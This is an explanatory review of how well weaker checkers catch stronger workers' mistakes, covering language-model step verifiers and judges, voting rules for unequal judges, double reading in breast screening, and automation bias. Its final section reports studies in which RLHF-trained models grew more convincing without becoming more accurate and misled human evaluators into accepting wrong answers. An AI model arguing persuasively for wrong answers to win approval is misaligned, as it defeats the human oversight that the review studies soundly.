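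A majority vote also can't catch a mistake that most of the reviews miss. On the same benchmark, Barkallah and colleagues instead failed a step if any one of eight reviews by GPT-5.4 mini flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps but raised more false alarms. Naik and colleagues' rule is a compromise. It requires 8 of 12 reviews to approve a proof, so five objections are enough to reject it.

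### Step-level scores in late 2026

*LeanPRM* (October 2026) reports step-level scores for four recent commercial models on a new benchmark of proofs. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs, so even the best model mislabelled at least one step in about one proof in five.

The checkers had to mark every step after the first error as wrong, so labelling a whole proof correctly meant finding the first error or correctly reporting that there was none. GPT-5 did this for 143 of Hard2Verify's 200 solutions (71.5%). The two results come from different proofs, so they don't measure how much checkers have improved.

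Research mathematics is harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues used 16 model-written proofs of research problems. Expert referees had identified 24 errors in the proofs. A single direct review by GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors, and about a quarter of its objections matched none of the errors the referees had identified.

### Do models check better than they solve?

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also checked their own Hard2Verify solutions. On all but a few problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This gives Pandit and colleagues some optimism that a checker may not need to be as capable as the worker.

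The comparison favours checking, however. If a worker gets 60% of the steps right, a checker that passes everything is also right about 60% of them. In the notation used earlier, the checker's score exceeds the worker's by

e·c − (1 − e)·f

so it comes out ahead whenever it catches more wrong steps than it flags right ones. Llama 3.3 70B missed 90% of the wrong steps, and its verdicts still matched the human marks on 61.4% of steps, while the workers had got only 58.1% right.

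When most steps are wrong, a checker can score higher than the worker just by guessing. A checker that flags steps at random is right about half the time, which beats a worker that got 30% of the steps right. The marking rule widens the gap because it counts every step after the first mistake as wrong. A worker who goes wrong at step 3 of 10 gets credit for two steps, but a checker who spots that mistake, passes the steps before it and fails the rest judges all ten correctly.

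Other benchmarks also give high scores to checkers that pass everything. *BioPRM* (2026) tests checkers on the steps of laboratory protocols, and a checker that passes every step is correct on 88.5% of them. Recchia and colleagues tested models on single sentences of model-written answers about surgery. The best model scored 0.936, close to the 0.940 of a majority vote by three clinicians on a smaller sample. On the same measure, a checker that passed every sentence the model saw would score about 0.81.

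Pandit and colleagues' comparison favors checking too much to show whether checking a step is easier than doing it. A fairer test could stop a solution at a given point and have the model write the next step. Separately, the model would judge a proposed next step that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the scoring would allow for the 50% it would get by guessing.

### A minimum of solving skill

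Pandit and colleagues also suggest that a checker may need a minimum level of skill at solving problems. Excluding the six process reward models, the other 23 models rank as checkers in roughly the order of their ability to solve very hard problems. The evidence is loose, because the study did not measure how well most of the checkers solve these problems.

If checking a step requires some minimum skill, that minimum is lower than the skill needed to solve the whole problem. Claude Sonnet 4 got very few of its own solutions entirely right, yet it caught 44% of the wrong steps in the full set. This figure somewhat overstates its checking ability, because the set includes its own solutions, whose mistakes were the easiest to catch.

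Krumdick and colleagues tested more directly whether judges can grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves, although the judges graded whole answers instead of steps. The test used 160 questions on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all of them, and three people marked each answer. Five of the models then judged the answers, with or without a correct reference answer written by a person. The table shows how well their judgments agreed with the human marks, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

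| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: no reference → reference | Questions it answered wrongly: no reference → reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges did far worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. A correct reference raised agreement on the same questions to between 0.56 and 0.81, so the judges had done worse mainly because they lacked the right answer, rather than because these questions are harder to judge.

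Having the judge write its own answer first does not solve this problem. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers, using its own answer as the reference raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Recchia and colleagues report a similar result for finding the first error in graduate-level science solutions. The best model found the error in 69% of flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3 found it in 79% when given a correct solution for comparison, although the margins of error overlap.

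Weak checkers sometimes reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about solar-cell research whose answers are statistics drawn from a large collection of data. Without the answer key, two small open models accepted 46% and 58% of the wrong answers and rejected 41% and 22% of the right ones, not far from guessing. Even Claude Opus, a strong checker, rejected 31% of the right answers because it could not verify the statistics without the key, though it accepted only 11% of the wrong ones.

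The reference answer also has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges reference answers deliberately altered to contain a mistake. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement with the human marks fell to 0.21, from 0.46 without a reference. Such mistakes also occur in practice. The 40 mathematics and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark with reference answers written by GPT-4. Fifteen of those answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

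## Pairs of unequal skill and how disagreements are settled

When a checker disagrees with a worker and nobody has the right answer, someone has to decide whose opinion counts. The simplest case is two people who independently answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a step is valid. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and neither person reports how sure they are. In 1982, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that the best rule for such cases is a weighted vote. Someone who is right with probability p gets a weight of

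log(p/(1 − p))

If each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the judge's odds of being right, a 90% accurate judge's vote weighs 2.20 and a 70% accurate judge's weighs 0.85, so the weaker judge alone never overrules the better one. Two 70% judges who agree still can't (1.69), but three can (2.54).

The weaker judge's opinion helps decide which answers to trust. In 100 questions, the two judges agree on about 66, and the better judge is right on 63 of those. They disagree on the other 34, and the better judge is right on 27. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the better judge is right from 90% to about 95%, and disagreement lowers it to about 79%. Seven of the better judge's ten mistakes are among the 34 disagreements. If another judge with 90% accuracy settles those 34 with a fresh opinion, overall accuracy rises to 93.6%.

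These figures assume that the judges' mistakes are independent, meaning that the weaker judge errs on three in ten questions whether or not the better judge gets them right. If the weaker judge instead shares half of the better judge's mistakes, agreement raises the better judge's reliability only to 93% and disagreement lowers it only to 83%. If the weaker judge shares three-quarters of them, the better judge is 90% reliable whether or not the two agree, so disagreement no longer helps identify which answers to escalate.

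### Pairs who share their confidence

The weighted vote treats the weaker judge as 70% reliable on every question, but people are sure of some answers and guess at others. A weaker judge who is sure may deserve to overrule a better one who is guessing. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, modelled pairs who share their confidence.

Each person perceives a signal of strength c blurred by random noise with standard deviation σ. A person's sensitivity, s, is proportional to 1/σ. In the model, people report what they perceived divided by their own σ, with a positive number for one answer and a negative number for the other. The pair adds the two reports and goes with the sign of the total. The total averages c/σ₁ + c/σ₂, and its standard deviation is √2 because each report has a standard deviation of 1. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

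(s₁ + s₂)/√2

The pair's sensitivity is higher than the better member's only if the weaker member's is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better member's. Dividing by σ makes the two reports equally noisy, but the weaker member's report contains less signal, and the sum weights both equally. An optimal pair would give more weight to the better member and reach a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's. To do that, they would have to communicate separately what they saw and how reliable their eyesight is.

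When the weaker member is 0.3 times as sensitive as the better one, a pair that shares confidence is 8% less sensitive than its better member, whereas an optimal pair would be 4% more sensitive. At a ratio of 0.8, sharing confidence is nearly optimal, with a gain of 27% compared with 28%. The table shows the corresponding accuracy on images that the better member judges correctly 90% of the time.

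| Weaker member's sensitivity relative to the better member's | Weaker member alone | Pair sharing confidence | Optimal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65.0% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.41 | 70.2% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.8 | 84.7% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

By coincidence, the 90% and 70% judges from the first example are almost exactly at break-even.

Bahrami and colleagues tested the model by showing pairs of people two brief displays of striped patches and asking which display contained a single patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed they talked until they settled on a joint answer. Fifteen pairs of similar sensitivity did better together than their better members did alone. The researchers then secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, both displays or neither, in random order. When only one partner had the noise,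 pairs on average did no better than their better member, and most pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse. The best-fit line crosses break-even at a ratio of about 0.43.

They also found that the benefit depended on talking. Pairs who talked outperformed their better member even when they never learned the correct answers. Pairs who could exchange only their choices did not outperform their better member, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial.

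Because the noise changed from trial to trial, the partners could not learn who was less reliable. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) gave the noise to the same partner every time, the one who had done worse in a preliminary test. Both partners also saw after each trial who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked were still significantly less sensitive than their better members. Another 15 pairs could not talk but saw how far each partner had moved a marker along a five-step confidence scale, and they did about as well as their better members.

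Replacing conversation with a confidence scale does not always help, though. When both partners saw equally clear displays, pairs who only talked outperformed their better member, while pairs who only used the scale showed no reliable gain. Pairs who used both did worse than pairs who only talked.

In the model, adding the two reports always gives the same answer as following the more confident partner. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, applied that rule to the confidence ratings of 29 pairs. The rule did worse than the better member when the sensitivity ratio was below about 0.6, a stricter limit than the model's 0.41, probably because real confidence ratings only loosely track accuracy. Unequal pairs did better than the rule when they made the joint decision themselves. They tended to side with the partner whose confidence better predicted accuracy, which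 the rule could not do.

### Replications with smells and changing scenes

Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with smells in *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*. Twenty pairs had to pick the odd one out of several scents and name scents from a list. Across all pairs, joint answers were no better than the better member's. Pairs of similar ability generally gained more, but this depended on when the researchers measured ability.

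When pairs had to pick out the odd scent, similarity measured about 40 days earlier predicted the gain. When they had to name scents, only similarity measured on the same day as the gain predicted it. This second result is weaker evidence because the similarity score and the gain both have the better member's score for that day in the denominator, so an unusually good or bad day for that person could produce a correlation by itself.

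Similar pairs disagreed less often but were no better at settling their disagreements. When exactly one partner was right, pairs chose the right answer 72% of the time for odd scents and 64% for names. When both were wrong, talking almost never helped.

Kawachi and Kawachi (2026), in *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion in a change detection task*, used a task closer to looking for mistakes. Pairs of friends watched two versions of a photograph alternate and had to decide whether anything had changed. Individuals noticed 53% of the changes and pairs noticed 70%, while false alarms stayed at about 1%. The 22 pairs were also more sensitive than the better member of each pair. A separate group who judged each scene twice without a partner did not improve, so a second try doesn't explain the gain.

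Kawachi and Kawachi suggest that equal skill may matter less here, because people who notice a change tend to be sure of it, whatever their overall skill. They did not compare equal with unequal pairs. If they are right, a weaker checker who can point to a specific mistake may be more useful than the contrast experiments imply. The worker can look at the step again and confirm the mistake, so they can settle the disagreement without deciding whose judgment is better in general.

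### Equal weight for unequal partners

People seem to find it hard to discount a less able partner's opinion. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, estimated how much weight partners in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions in a perceptual task. Partners gave their own and each other's opinions nearly equal weight regardless of ability, even when the researchers told them about the gap or when they could earn money for being right together.

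If the 90% and 70% judges settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, they would be right 80% of the time, ten percentage points less often than the better judge alone. *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) suggests that people may treat one another as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for hard decisions. Members of small groups also tend to match the confidence that others express, which hides one of the few signs of who is more reliable. Deciding in advance who has the final say would avoid some of these problems, but only if someone has measured who is better.

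### Second readers in breast screening

In breast screening, radiologists' disagreements are usually about whether to recall a woman for further tests, and in many cases follow-up later shows who was right. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two of 13 experienced radiologists read each one without knowing the other's opinion, and the programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged.

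The first readers flagged 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers flagged another 612, of whom 82 had cancer, so the other 530 recalls were false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small or had not yet become invasive. Treating such cancers early can save lives, but some of them would never have caused harm.

By the next screening round, 866 of the women had a cancer diagnosis. First readers had found about 71% of these cancers and missed 250, and second readers caught 33% of the missed ones. Since both readers came from the same team, second readers would probably also have found about 71% of all the cancers. Their lower catch rate on the missed cancers suggests that a cancer one radiologist misses is often hard for another to see. Some of the 250 may also have been invisible on the mammogram or have developed later.

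The earlier Dutch study of 106,093 mammograms by Duijm and colleagues shows the effect of expertise more directly. Two of its eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and as second readers they made 25 of the 37 detections that second readers added. This count depends partly on how many films each radiologist read second, but the two specialists also had the highest sensitivity of the eight when they took part in double reading, at 77% and 71%. Time spent in screening did not predict how many cancers a radiologist found, so years of experience would have been a poor measure of the skill gap.

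The less-trained readers were useful too. Pairs of radiographers (the staff who take the images) read the films and flagged 713 women whom two radiologists had not referred, and 64 of these women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists then reviewed the 713 cases, knowing what the radiographers had seen, and referred 122. The table shows how many false recalls each source of extra flags caused, or would have caused, for every additional cancer found.

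| Extra flags | Women | Cancers | False recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist, every flag followed (Coolen and colleagues) | 612 | 82 | 6.5 |
| Second radiologist, after discussion (Duijm and colleagues) | 148 | 37 | 3.0 |
| Radiographers, accepted by radiologists on review (Duijm and colleagues) | 122 | 36 | 2.4 |
| Radiographers, rejected by radiologists on review (Duijm and colleagues) | 591 | 28 | 20.1 |

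Coolen and colleagues studied a later, digital programme that recalled more women, so their row isn't directly comparable with the others. In the study by Duijm and colleagues, the radiologists were good at picking out the radiographers' more reliable flags, but they rejected the flags for 28 of the 64 cancers. Whether to follow the rejected flags depends on how many needless recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer. The Nitzan–Paroush weights shown earlier assume that a missed cancer and a needless recall are equally bad, so they can't be used to make that decision.

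One radiologist and two radiographers could have found more cancers than two radiologists, with a sensitivity of 75.2% instead of 68.6%, if the programme had referred every woman whom any of the three flagged. Referrals would have risen from 1.36% of women to 1.96%. This is one of the few medical results on weaker readers checking stronger ones, but it doesn't show how a single radiographer would do, because two acted together.

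### Matching readers by their error rates

Screening programmes usually pair readers at random. In *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) asked whether pairing readers with similar or opposite error rates would work better. This is hard to tell from real data because only two people read each mammogram. The researchers fitted a model to about 3.2 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway and used it to simulate how any reader would judge any case.

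In the model, the log odds that reader j flags case k are

r_j + C_k

The first term measures how readily the reader flags cases in general, and the second measures how suspicious the case looks to all readers. Gommers and colleagues fitted the model separately to women with and without cancer, so each reader has two values of r. For a woman with cancer, a low C means the tumour is easy to miss. For a healthy woman, a high C means a harmless feature looks like cancer.

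The case term matters because differences in case difficulty lead readers to err on the same cases. On average, each Norwegian reader flagged 5.1% of healthy women. Two readers judging independently would have flagged about 9.9%. Real pairs flagged 8.0%, so both readers must have flagged the same women far more often than by chance. The researchers used how often pairs disagreed to estimate how much cases differ in difficulty, because this can't be estimated from a reader's average.

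They then simulated a year of screening in each country, with 16 readers and 4,000 examinations a day. A pair flagged a case if either reader did. Each cell in the table shows the share of cancers flagged, then the share of healthy women flagged.

| Pairing | Sweden | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60.5% / 3.50% | 78.7% / 4.17% | 69.5% / 5.10% |
| Random pairs | 68.0% / 4.74% | 85.4% / 5.76% | 80.7% / 8.30% |
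| Similar at flagging cancers | 64.7% / 4.67% | 81.2% / 5.77% | 78.8% / 8.26% |
| Opposite at flagging cancers | 68.0% / 4.75% | 86.2% / 5.77% | 80.4% / 8.30% |
| Similar at flagging healthy women | 66.8% / 4.50% | 85.4% / 5.51% | 80.3% / 8.03% |

A pair's total is the sum of the two readers' flagged cases minus the cases both flag. Pairing the same readers differently changes only this overlap. Suppose two readers each flag 60% of cancers, two others each flag 90%, and their judgments are independent. If similar readers are paired, one pair finds 84% and the other 99%, for an average of 91.5%. If each weaker reader is paired with a stronger one, both pairs find 96%. Pairing readers who were similar at flagging cancers therefore lowered detection in all three countries. Overlap is useful for false alarms, though, and pairing readers who flagged similar shares of healthy women reduced the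 number flagged by 3–5%, with no significant drop in cancer detection.

Pairing opposites made no significant difference compared with random pairing, though by this reasoning it should have done better. Random pairs are already mixed much of the time. The simulated opposites also weren't as different as they could have been, because the least sensitive reader worked with one just above the middle instead of with the most sensitive.

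Another reason is that the case term ranks all cancers on a single scale of difficulty for every reader, so readers in the model can differ in how readily they flag cases but not in which kinds of cancer they see best. A real pair in which one reader is good at spotting calcium deposits and the other distorted tissue might do better than the model predicts.

### Rules for settling a disagreement

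The rule for settling disagreements can matter more than the choice of partner. Suppose a better reader flags 85% of cancers and 4% of healthy women, a weaker reader flags 65% and 6%, and their judgments are independent.

| Rule | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Better reader alone | 85.0% | 4.0% |
| Either reader flags | 94.8% | 9.8% |
| Both readers must flag | 55.3% | 0.2% |
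| A third reader as good as the better one arbitrates | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| A third reader as good as the weaker one arbitrates | 80.9% | 0.8% |

The differences would be smaller in practice because readers find the same cases hard. As with the skin biopsies, the results depend heavily on the arbitrator. If the arbitrator is weak, the three readers together raise fewer false alarms than the better reader alone but also find fewer cancers.

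Arbitration with a fresh reading amounts to a majority vote of three, as in the biopsy simulations, so it can't correct a mistake that the first two readers share. The Swedish and Norwegian programmes partly deal with this by discussing the case before recalling a woman whom both readers flagged, while most centres in England recall her straight away.

The effect of a consensus meeting is harder to calculate because it depends on who persuades whom. In the study by Duijm and colleagues, discussion changed little. Referring everyone flagged by either radiologist would have led to 1,473 referrals and 530 detected cancers, compared with 1,448 referrals and 528 detected cancers after discussion. This is probably because a patient was still referred if either radiologist wanted it after the discussion. A meeting that required both to agree would probably have dropped more cases.

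### When a majority beats its best member

A majority vote ignores differences in skill, so weak members can outvote a strong one. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the 90% judge alone. With two 80% judges instead, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. The break-even point is 75%, where two colleagues who agree against the 90% judge are as likely to be right as that judge.

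In a 2016 PNAS study, Kurvers and colleagues found the same pattern in medical diagnoses. They combined doctors' independent diagnoses by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis. With either rule, groups of doctors with similar accuracy tended to beat their best member, while in groups with more varied skill the best member did better. *Diagnoses*, a Max Planck Society press release about the study, concludes that accuracy should be a key criterion when hospitals group doctors, including pairs for reading mammograms.

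Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used test readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. They compared three rules for combining a group's readings: a majority vote, a quorum that recalls a woman when the share of readers who flag her reaches a set threshold, and a quorum that uses the Nitzan–Paroush weights. On average, all three rules beat the best radiologist in the group, even when the researchers drew the groups at random.

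With a suitable quorum, five radiologists found 86.1% of the cancers, compared with 76.2% for a single reader, at about the same false-alarm rate. Adding the weights improved accuracy only slightly. This may mean the radiologists were similar enough in skill for random groups to work well, which would explain why the result differs from the one for mixed groups in the 2016 study. The readers flagged about a third of the healthy women, far more than in European screening, so the size of the gain may be different in ordinary practice.

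### Pooling open-ended diagnoses

A diagnosis can be wrong in hundreds of ways, unlike a yes-or-no decision about recall. Doctors working independently are therefore less likely to make the same mistake, and even modestly skilled colleagues can help.

In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined doctors' and medical students' answers to 1,572 teaching cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform. Each person had listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers gave a person's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up the weights for each diagnosis. They counted an answer as correct if any of the top three diagnoses was right.

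Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, groups of two about 75%, and groups of nine 85.6%. These scores allowed three guesses, which makes them all look high without favouring anyone. When only the top diagnosis counted, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time, still about 20 points better than individuals. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (2023) found a similar benefit with software that matches differently worded diagnoses. On 1,333 cases from the same platform, accuracy rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten.

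Barnett and colleagues also compared groups of non-specialists with single specialists on cases in the specialist's own field. Individual non-specialists were right 63.9% of the time, specialists 66.3%, and pairs of non-specialists 77.7%. Because the specialists were only 2.4 points more accurate than individual non-specialists, this result does not show that weaker colleagues can outperform a much better one.

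## When the checker defers to the work being checked

A second opinion is most useful when the checker forms it independently. A checker who sees the worker's verdict first may drift towards it and approve mistakes they would have flagged alone. This lowers the catch rate even though the checker's skill has not changed.

In the earlier example, a worker who is right 90% of the time and a checker who is right 70% of the time disagreed on 34 of every 100 questions. Sending those disagreements to a third judge, who is also right 90% of the time, raised accuracy from 90% to 93.6%. Now suppose the checker sees the worker's answers and adopts them in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. The checker's own accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, because the worker is usually right. But only 17 disagreements reach the judge, and final accuracy is 91.8%, half the earlier gain. If the checker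 always adopted the worker's answer, the checker would be right 90% of the time, but no disagreements would reach the judge and final accuracy would stay at 90%.

Less skilled checkers have more reason to defer to the worker. If the worker is right 90% of the time, a checker who is right 70% of the time and only wants the best answer should adopt the worker's answer, while one who is right 95% of the time should not. Deferring becomes a mistake when the checker's job is to find the worker's errors. A less skilled checker also has less reliable judgment for deciding which of the worker's answers to doubt.

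### Trust and deference

Researchers can separate reasonable trust from deference by comparing how checkers respond to right and wrong work. Checkers who examine the work should move towards the worker's verdict more often when it is right than when it is wrong, while those who know only that the worker is usually right will do so just as often in both cases.

One sensible strategy is to answer the questions you know and accept the worker's answer to the rest. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people with a language model's help did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this strategy explains part of that encouraging result. On factual questions in the 2022 experiment, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, so the gains do not seem to have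 come from cross-examining it. If people gained mainly by knowing things that the model did not, their advantage will shrink as models learn more.

Checkers can also trust a better worker too little. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with access to it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access would probably have done better if they had adopted its answers more often.

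*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why residents revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their classification because the AI highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. When residents changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI.

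### Experience and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that guides what doctors do next. For every mammogram, the radiologists saw a category suggested by a supposed AI system, which was simulated so the researchers could control when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

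Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 residents and 15 written cases in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026). A language model invented the cases and estimated the cancer risk in each. Two radiologists checked the cases and decided the correct answers. Each resident saw some cases with a fitting estimate and others with an estimate that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category and how often the residents recommended the right next step.

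| Readers | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. A hospital that compared its radiologists only on those cases would therefore not learn which of them could catch the AI's mistakes.

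The large drops in the radiologists' accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with readings made without the AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so part of each drop may come from correct suggestions raising accuracy above its usual level. The very experienced group had only five members, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The suggestions were also wrong far more often than one would expect from software in clinical use.

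The advanced residents could evidently tell good estimates from bad ones. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. Early-stage residents had medians of 4 and 3, and their accuracy on malignant cases fell from 92% to 48% when the AI wrongly suggested a lower risk.

On malignant cases, the advanced residents did slightly better with wrong AI estimates (96%) than with right ones (88%), which doesn't fit a simple account of deference. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that an implausible estimate may have made them look more carefully, but the difference could easily be chance. The early-stage residents' errors were partly due to lack of skill, because they put only 44% of malignant cases in the right category even when the AI was right.

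In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Both groups looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the hand and arm, first alone and then with an AI's output. When the AI was wrong, its output lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, the students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and the qualified radiographers' by 14.7. If these effects held for other AI systems, students would benefit from one that was right more than about 42% of the time, and qualified radiographers from one that was right more than about 23% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right on 12 of 21 examinations, and both groups became more accurate overall.

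This difference between students and staff is uncertain. Each participant saw only three examinations, many used a phone, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly under any condition. Participants also started out less accurate on the examinations the AI got right (49%) than on those it got wrong (62%), which left more room for good advice to help. The clearest difference was that students reported changing their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

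### False flags and missed findings

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false mark.

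The software had placed false marks where there was no aneurysm. Inexperienced readers working without it were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the marked spot had no aneurysm. When they could see the mark, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings with or without the software.

However, the inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but in such a small study the drop could be due to chance. Relying on good software may be worth some extra scans for readers who otherwise miss about three aneurysms in ten.

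Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted that there was an aneurysm. More skill at reading scans wouldn't remove that pressure.

Experienced readers may be more vulnerable when the AI misses something. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports on a study by Taib and colleagues that directly measured how much an earlier verdict can lower the catch rate, by comparing readings with and without AI. Radiologists with considerable experience of mammography read 60 mammograms. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. For the cancers the AI missed, the radiologists' sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

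But the radiologists did better with the AI on cases where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. A mark gives an experienced reader something specific to examine and reject. Without a mark, the reader has to search the whole image, and eye tracking suggested that radiologists searched slightly less actively when the AI had missed the cancer. This may also explain why the advanced residents resisted falsely low risk estimates. Their written cases already described the abnormality, so they did not have to find it.

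### When the first reader is a person

In the Scottish breast screening programme, the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations by 11 readers at one centre. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with less experienced ones.

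Two readers who judge independently should agree equally often whichever of them reads first. At this centre, four of the ten readers who could be tested had significantly different levels of agreement with the same partners depending on whether they read first or second. Together with the effect of experience, this is good evidence that the first verdict influences the second, especially when the second reader is junior.

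The records did not show who had looked at the first opinion, so the study can't measure the effect of sighted reading. It found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers detected or women recalled. That is only weak reassurance, because some pairs had read few cases and the study did not include cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which are the ones that would reveal a mistake shared by both readers.

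*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used computer records for 1,119,191 women at 43 screening centres in England, including whether the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that opinion and 33.0% if they could. When the first reader did not want a recall, seeing the opinion made almost no difference. At women's first screening, for example, the estimated chance that second readers would want a recall was 2.33% if they could not see the opinion and 2.32% if they could.

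Sighted readers therefore seem to have copied recalls but not clearances, whereas the radiologists in Taib and colleagues' study were misled when the AI missed something. This may be partly because first readers in England clear about 95% of women, so the second reader learns little from another clearance. Readers may find an image that the AI leaves unmarked more reassuring in a test set with many cancers. The first opinion also came from a person in one study and a machine in the other.

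### Persuasive answers from language models

A language model's wrong answer may come with a fluent argument that makes it harder to reject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training can make this worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. After this training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

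In another 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues had models argue for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one the other half. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate.

People in Wen and colleagues' study had only a few minutes to judge an answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues tested whether more time would solve the problem. They had 106 paid freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

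Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Some participants received a $15 bonus per correct answer, but this did not stop them from becoming more confident in wrong answers. The group was right 74% of the time with GPT-4's answer alone and 73% when the model also suggested what to research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer would have worked just as well.

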